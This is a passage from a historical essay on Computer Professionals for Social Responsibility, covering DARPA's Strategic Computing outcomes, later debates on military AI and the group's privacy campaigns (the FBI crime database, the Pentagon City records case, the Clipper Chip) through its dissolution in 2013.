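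The CPSR authors had predicted this kind of failure, but the schedule was also partly to blame. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, complained in late 1987 that the work was "too much demo-driven," because the company spent much of its effort looking for existing techniques that would get it through the next demonstration. His complaint supports Winograd's worry about the conditions attached to military funding. The Army had never asked for the vehicle, and one officer objected that it was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA canceled it in April 1988.

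The pilot's associate got further. In a flight simulator in March 1988, Lockheed's version dealt with a stuck fuel valve, planned a new mission and advised the pilot on evasive action. It needed 180 minutes to compute 30 minutes of flight. Faster computers could fix that, but other problems were harder. The associate's several expert systems sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice, and it could not recognize certain maneuvers or predict where they would lead. Two Air Force officers who ran the project wrote in 1991 that it "often needed nonexistent technology." The project ended around then without producing anything pilots could use in combat.

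The naval system succeeded. Its developers installed a test version near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor and gave it the same data that the headquarters received, but kept it separate from real operations. Navy officers tried it and told the developers what was wrong. By 1987 it could do in 90 minutes some planning tasks that had taken 15 hours. The conditions were much easier than those that worried CPSR, because officers could reject the program's suggestions and the developers could test it against the real world, which Smith had considered the only adequate test.

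Later in the program, DARPA also supported DART, a logistics planner. Roland and Shiman write that it "is said to have contributed enough" to the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything that Strategic Computing had spent on AI, though they don't present this as their own calculation. DART planned how to load and move supplies, which is very different from deciding whether to fire.

DARPA spent about $1 billion on the program between 1983 and 1993, and people still disagree about whether it was worth it. Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, judges that DARPA promised too much and that its original AI goals had disappeared by 1990. She applies the CPSR authors' phrase "ordinary naivete, unwarranted optimism" to the program, although they were writing about AI researchers' unkept promises in general. *Computer technology*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book in Issues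 in Science and Technology, says it would be misleading to call the program a failure.

Results varied widely between fields. Speech recognition and language programs met or exceeded the goals set in 1983. By 1987 a system at Carnegie Mellon could recognize 1,000 spoken words in real time with more than 90 percent accuracy. Computer vision and the general-purpose expert system were the biggest disappointments. These results support CPSR's doubts about expert systems more than they support the fear, common among its members, that DARPA was about to produce "killer robots." Roland and Shiman found no evidence for the suspicion that Strategic Computing was a cover for the missile defense program.

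### Common sense without rules

The successor to the canceled land vehicle took a different approach to AI. Carnegie Mellon had been building its own experimental vehicles with DARPA funding, and in 1988 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student there, described a driving program based on a neural network, which adjusts itself to fit examples instead of following written rules. He trained it on about 1,200 simulated pictures of roads. In 1995 a later system, which combined this approach with others, steered a vehicle for 98 percent of the way from Washington to San Diego, the Good Science Project reports. The system failed at night on new asphalt in Kansas that had no painted lines.

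Today's language models also learn from examples, in the form of enormous amounts of text, and they have made the comparison with a small child out of date. A model can give sensible advice about a fallen tree on the way to a friend's house, although no programmer wrote a rule about trees. Fully automatic translation, which CPSR cited as a failed promise of AI, is now routine. CPSR was right that programmers could not write common sense down as rules, but its conclusion that AI systems would therefore lack common sense no longer follows.

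A model that learns from examples might not be reliable in a war, because there are no examples of a large nuclear attack. An enemy will also look for inputs that mislead it. And it is harder to inspect than an expert system, which DARPA had promoted partly for its ability to explain its reasoning.

In several military uses of AI, as in the naval battle manager, software makes suggestions and people approve them. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, uses machine learning to find objects of interest in drone video and other data. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024 that Israeli officers in Gaza often spent about 20 seconds on each person a system called Lavender had marked as a target. The Israeli military disputed this account and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. If the report is right, the 1985 conclusion applies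 even to a very capable system, because a person can do little in 20 seconds to catch its mistakes.

Some drones in Ukraine can keep following a target after jamming cuts their radio link. This goes further than anything that came out of Strategic Computing, though a person still picks the target. Governments have been more cautious about nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden, who had questioned Cooper 40 years earlier, agreed with China's leader, Xi Jinping, that humans should keep control over the decision to use them.

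Suchman continued to develop the 1985 argument. The laws of war require soldiers to distinguish fighters from civilians, and at a 2016 United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva she argued that this takes an awareness of the situation that nobody can fully specify for a machine in advance. A defender of AI can answer that a learning system does not need a full specification. Her 2020 article *Algorithmic warfare and the reinvention of accuracy* argues that a weapon may hit exactly the person its operators aimed at, and that person may still be the wrong target. This objection is harder to answer, because more training data will not help if the people who label the examples are mistaken about who is a legitimate target.

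She is also the clearest link between CPSR and current campaigns. She joined the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars that helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In 2018 she co-wrote its open letter supporting Google employees who objected to the company's work on Project Maven. Google decided that year not to renew the contract. Finn and DuPont compare CPSR with recent activism among technology workers, including the Tech Workers Coalition and protests at Google. They describe a revival of interest in the same questions but do not claim that the newer groups descend from CPSR.

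## The move to privacy, and the end in 2013

CPSR's civil liberties work began during its campaign against missile defense, partly by accident. Gary Chapman, the executive director, wrote in a 1987 email that he and Severo Ornstein had wanted more variety in the newsletter and were receiving good articles on computers and civil liberties. They ran several in the winter 1986 issue and told readers that the subject had always been part of CPSR's charter. Civil liberties activists then began to see the group as an ally, according to Finn and DuPont, who found the email. In a later press release, CPSR (1990) described a more deliberate start in 1985, when President Reagan tried to restrict access to government computer systems.

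CPSR's work on privacy grew as military computing became less urgent. In April 1990 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moved its Doomsday Clock, a symbol of how close the world is to catastrophe, from six minutes before midnight to ten, and the next year to seventeen. CPSR's leaders disagreed about whether to continue with military computing, take up several subjects, or close down. Many founders had become less active or left.

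Money was short too. Membership peaked in 1988–89 at 3,100 people in 21 chapters, then fell to 2,100 by 1991 and 1,800 by 1995. The foundations that had supported the early work stopped giving. Eric Roberts, then CPSR's secretary, called the situation in 1989 the "most serious fiscal crisis" since the founding, and the board feared it could not pay the staff. When Chapman announced he was leaving, CPSR could not afford to replace him immediately.

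In July 1990 a new organization, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), gave CPSR $275,000 over two years, the largest donation it ever received. EFF's founders were Mitch Kapor, who had started the software company Lotus, the libertarian programmer John Gilmore, and John Perry Barlow, a former lyricist for the Grateful Dead. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and an anonymous donor contributed to the grant. CPSR could spend it only on civil liberties. (CPSR's announcement of the grant gives its membership as over 20,000, which must be a mistake.)

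The fall 1990 newsletter carried almost nothing about CPSR's older subjects. It opened with an essay by Barlow about hackers and reprinted EFF's mission statement. But the issue also raised privacy concerns about Lotus Marketplace, a database of households and businesses that Kapor's former company had developed with the credit bureau Equifax. EFF's money clearly influenced what CPSR worked on, but CPSR still criticized a product with close ties to its donor.

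### The FBI's crime database

The grant expanded a program that already had one success. The National Crime Information Center (NCIC) is an FBI database that police officers search to check, for example, whether a driver is wanted. In the late 1980s it held about 19 million files. Representative Don Edwards asked CPSR to review the FBI's plans for a major upgrade.

In their 1988 report, CPSR's reviewers argued that the system was too unreliable and could produce false matches. The group had made the same argument about nuclear warning systems, but the danger here was smaller, since a court could later release someone whom an officer might arrest by mistake. The reviewers also saw serious threats to privacy. One proposed feature would have let the FBI track the movements of people who had not been charged with a crime. More reliable software would not have answered that objection, because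 accurate tracking would have invaded their privacy even more.

Soon after the report came out, the FBI announced that it would drop the tracking feature. It kept the NCIC database and went on with the upgrade. Finn and DuPont write that the FBI "dropped NCIC", but in a note they quote Roberts, who claimed only that it had dropped the tracking proposal. In *ADP Procurement* (1991), GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, found strong support for the upgrade among users. Roberts wrote that CPSR's report received public credit for the FBI's decision to drop tracking. That is plausible, though the evidence comes mostly from CPSR itself. GAO (1993) took the report seriously enough to use it as one of three assessments of the database by computer security experts.

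Marc Rotenberg ran the Washington office, which became CPSR's second headquarters. CPSR had hired him for his ability to lobby officials directly, a major departure from its early guidelines on lobbying. He and his colleagues testified before Congress, requested government records, sued when agencies refused, and recruited experts to sign letters. In 1989 CPSR warned a House committee that rushing to punish "the malicious acts of the few" could discourage useful work by many others. CPSR said a subcommittee later followed its advice on amendments to the computer crime law.

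### The dispute of 1991

CPSR's leaders held a retreat in February 1991 to discuss the group's direction, and several sent their views beforehand. Terry Winograd complained that most of the civil liberties work was "produced by lawyers, not computer professionals," and that the lawyers were making legal and social arguments. He did not think his own professional knowledge had much to do with it, and he believed the same was true of most members. Ornstein saw no way to argue that CPSR's expertise qualified it to work on most of the underlying problems.

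Others had related worries. Lucy Suchman remarked that people sometimes described CPSR's course as "drift" and sometimes as "development." Jeff Johnson, a board member, wanted to revive the work on reliability because the military would keep using computers in critical systems after the Cold War. Winograd suggested splitting CPSR into a civil liberties organization and a "left-wing computer-professional community."

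CPSR had initially chosen technical arguments because its members were qualified to make them. Winograd and Ornstein applied the same principle to privacy, since programmers are no better qualified than anyone else to decide whether a police search is constitutional.

Roberts, who had become president in 1990, had already argued for the new work. He thought so much misinformation was circulating about computer networks that politicians might adopt "terribly misguided public policy," and he wanted to connect technical people with policymakers. Jerry Berman of the American Civil Liberties Union, speaking at Stanford about the FBI database, had called for computer professionals who would act like public interest lawyers. If Roberts and Berman were right, lawyers working on computer cases needed programmers to explain what the machines could do. CPSR's two best-known cases of the next few years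 differed greatly in how much they depended on such knowledge.

### The raid at Pentagon City

On November 6, 1992, young members of a club named after *2600*, a magazine about computers and telephones, met in the food court of the Pentagon City Mall in Arlington, Virginia. Security guards asked for identification, wrote down names, confiscated some bags of computer books and printouts, and told everyone to leave. *The Washington Post* reported that at least one Secret Service agent was present.

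Four days after the raid, CPSR asked the Secret Service for its records under the Freedom of Information Act, arguing that the public had a right to know what part the agency had played. It sued on February 4, 1993, and the headline of the press release announcing the suit called the incident an "illegal search" (CPSR, 1993). A month later the Secret Service acknowledged that it had records about the incident. In another release, CPSR (1993) said this confirmed suspicions that the agency had been involved. The acknowledgment did not prove involvement, since an agency can hold records about an event without having taken part in it.

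The records belonged to an investigation of telephone fraud. In July 1994, in *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility v. United States Secret Service*, Judge Louis Oberdorfer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered the agency to release them after removing details that could harm the investigation. He saw little threat to anyone's privacy because the group had met in full view of a busy mall.

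The Secret Service appealed and won on that point. In *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility v. United States Secret Service*, Buckley (1996) held for the appeals court that the agency could withhold the names of people in its files, except for any of the eight club members who had signed waivers. CPSR had offered no evidence of illegal activity by the agency, so the judges found no public interest to weigh against the privacy of the others. Although CPSR was by then known for defending privacy, it had argued for less privacy than the court granted. But the judges refused to presume that everyone who informs on hackers expects confidentiality, and they let the agency protect only one of its four sources on grounds of confidentiality.

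In April 1996, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered the release of the remaining information, and the case was dismissed that August, according to the docket for *Computer Profession v. U.S. Secret Service*. Neither court had to decide who was responsible for the raid. The case supports Winograd's objection, because it depended on exemptions in a records law and required almost no knowledge of computers.

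### The Clipper Chip

The Clipper Chip suited computer scientists better as a subject. The White House announced it on April 16, 1993, as a device for encrypting telephone calls. Two government agencies would hold the keys to the chips, and investigators with legal authorization could obtain them and listen in. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, had designed the encryption method and kept it secret. A few outside experts reviewed the method at the government's invitation and supported the proposal in July 1993, but other cryptographers could not check their work.

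In January 1994 CPSR coordinated a letter to President Clinton from more than three dozen specialists who objected to the Clipper plan. The signers included Whitfield Diffie, Martin Hellman and Ronald Rivest, all pioneers of modern cryptography (CPSR 1994). They objected that agencies concerned mainly with surveillance had developed the plan in secret. The government described Clipper as voluntary, but the signers replied that competing standards would probably not survive the government's influence on the market. They also expected the plan to discourage people from developing better privacy technology.

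The White House adopted Clipper on February 4 anyway. Three days later, CPSR (1994) announced a national campaign against it. The group had been collecting signatures over the internet since January. According to CPSR's *"Clipper" Petition Delivered to White House* (1994), it delivered a petition from more than 47,000 people on April 29. Nearly a thousand people had responded from government and military sites. In *Emotion vs. Reason in the Clipper "Debate"*, Weinstein (1994) complained that many of the messages he received as moderator of an online privacy forum consisted of personal attacks and poor arguments.

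In July 1994, Vice President Al Gore seemed to retreat from Clipper in a letter to Representative Maria Cantwell. Rotenberg's new organization, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), was suspicious. EPIC (1994) put the word "reversal" in quotation marks and titled its special edition "Son of Clipper." *Clipper (The Escrowed Encryption Standard)*, an MIT course page, recounts that in 1995 EPIC obtained documents in which the FBI had concluded in 1993 that Clipper could succeed only if the government outlawed the alternatives. The signers had been right to doubt that the plan would stay voluntary, at least as far as the FBI's intentions went.

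The chip never came into wide use. CPSR can take only part of the credit, since industry and other civil liberties groups also opposed the chip. Still, its members' expertise mattered, because cryptographers could explain why they did not trust a method they were not allowed to examine.

### A change of philosophy?

Finn and DuPont think the move to privacy was part of a larger change in how CPSR saw technology. In their account, the early members believed that a technology carries values and pushes society in a certain direction, so they tried to limit what the military built. The later CPSR treated technology as a tool that good design could make beneficial. It moved closer to Silicon Valley's optimism and found it harder to criticize the industry's growing power. Finn and DuPont also consider the later work more politically effective but less courageous, because the early members had criticized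 the programs that funded their own field.

The evidence only partly fits this. In 1991 CPSR co-sponsored a conference on encryption with EFF and the encryption company RSA Data Security, and supporters of a statement released that year praised privacy technology for strengthening "economic competitiveness." But in its campaigns on the FBI database and Clipper, CPSR again told the government not to build something. The founders had not opposed computers in general either, since Ornstein, Smith and Suchman had accepted AI research. Finn and DuPont concentrate on the years up to 1992, and most of the seven leading members they interviewed were from the early group. They acknowledge that people who lived through the events may not recognize their version.

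CPSR's plans for a national computer network show how mixed its views were. In 1993, as the Clinton administration promoted a National Information Infrastructure, CPSR wrote a report on how the network could serve the public, and Rotenberg handed Gore a copy. CPSR warned in the report that the network "cannot be limited to the commercial sphere", but it also wanted an "open market for content." It hoped a well-designed network would revive local communities.

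### Conferences, networks and an award

Members also worked on subjects other than privacy in these years. Chapman started the 21st Century Project, which received $100,000 from the Rockefeller Foundation and aimed to turn American technology policy toward peaceful and environmentally sound purposes. The project helped in a successful campaign to make SEMATECH, a group of chip makers partly funded by the Pentagon, consult environmental organizations and labor unions. Chapman later taught at the University of Texas and helped set up Austin's first public internet stations.

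CPSR also ran three series of conferences:

- **Directions and Implications of Advanced Computing (DIAC)**, from 1987, dealt with the social effects of computing.
- **The Participatory Design Conference** brought to the United States a Scandinavian labor practice of the 1970s, in which workers help design the systems they will use.
- **Computers, Freedom and Privacy**, from 1991, continued until 2015. CPSR ran it until 1995, and the Association for Computing Machinery took over its management in 1999.

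The Seattle chapter created the Seattle Community Network, and Doug Schuler's Public Sphere Project began within CPSR. Some members worked on internet governance, including the policies of ICANN, the organization that coordinates domain names.

From 1987 CPSR gave the Norbert Wiener Award, named after the mathematician who founded cybernetics, for socially responsible work in computing. The first two winners were David Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum. Later winners included Rotenberg, Kapor and Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP. CPSR gave the award every year until 2005, and then only in 2008 and 2013.

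### How CPSR ended

EPIC opened on April 29, 1994, the day CPSR delivered its Clipper petition. CPSR and the Fund for Constitutional Government sponsored it jointly, and Rotenberg became its head. The separation was not complete at first, and EPIC's *New Privacy Center Established* (1994) still gave a CPSR email address. But EPIC took over the Pentagon City lawsuit and became a leading privacy organization in its own right. CPSR had spent EFF's money by then, so within about a year it lost both its largest source of funds and the director of its most effective program. EPIC had in effect become the separate civil liberties organization that Winograd had suggested, but the members who remained in CPSR did not become the left-wing community he had imagined alongside it.

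CPSR continued for almost two more decades as its membership shrank. Stanford Libraries' *Guide to the Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility Records* (2019) lists 96 boxes of papers that the group donated in 2008. An online profile from June 2011, *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR)*, mentions members in 26 countries but lists the group as "Inactive." Schuler was CPSR's acting executive director.

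CPSR dissolved in May 2013. In his announcement, Schuler attributed this to the apparent end of the age of participatory membership organizations, which he suspected was not a good thing. This can explain only part of the decline. CPSR lost more than 40 percent of its members between its peak and 1995, just as computers were becoming more important in public life. The danger that first brought its members together had receded, and the organizations that grew out of CPSR or alongside it could work on privacy with paid staff and no chapters. Schuler counted hundreds of groups, if not thousands, that had taken up CPSR's concerns.

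He announced the last Wiener Award at the same time. It went to Chapman, who had died in 2010. Schuler and his colleagues had also begun a catalog of organizations that would have been CPSR's natural allies, and he asked readers to add their own.
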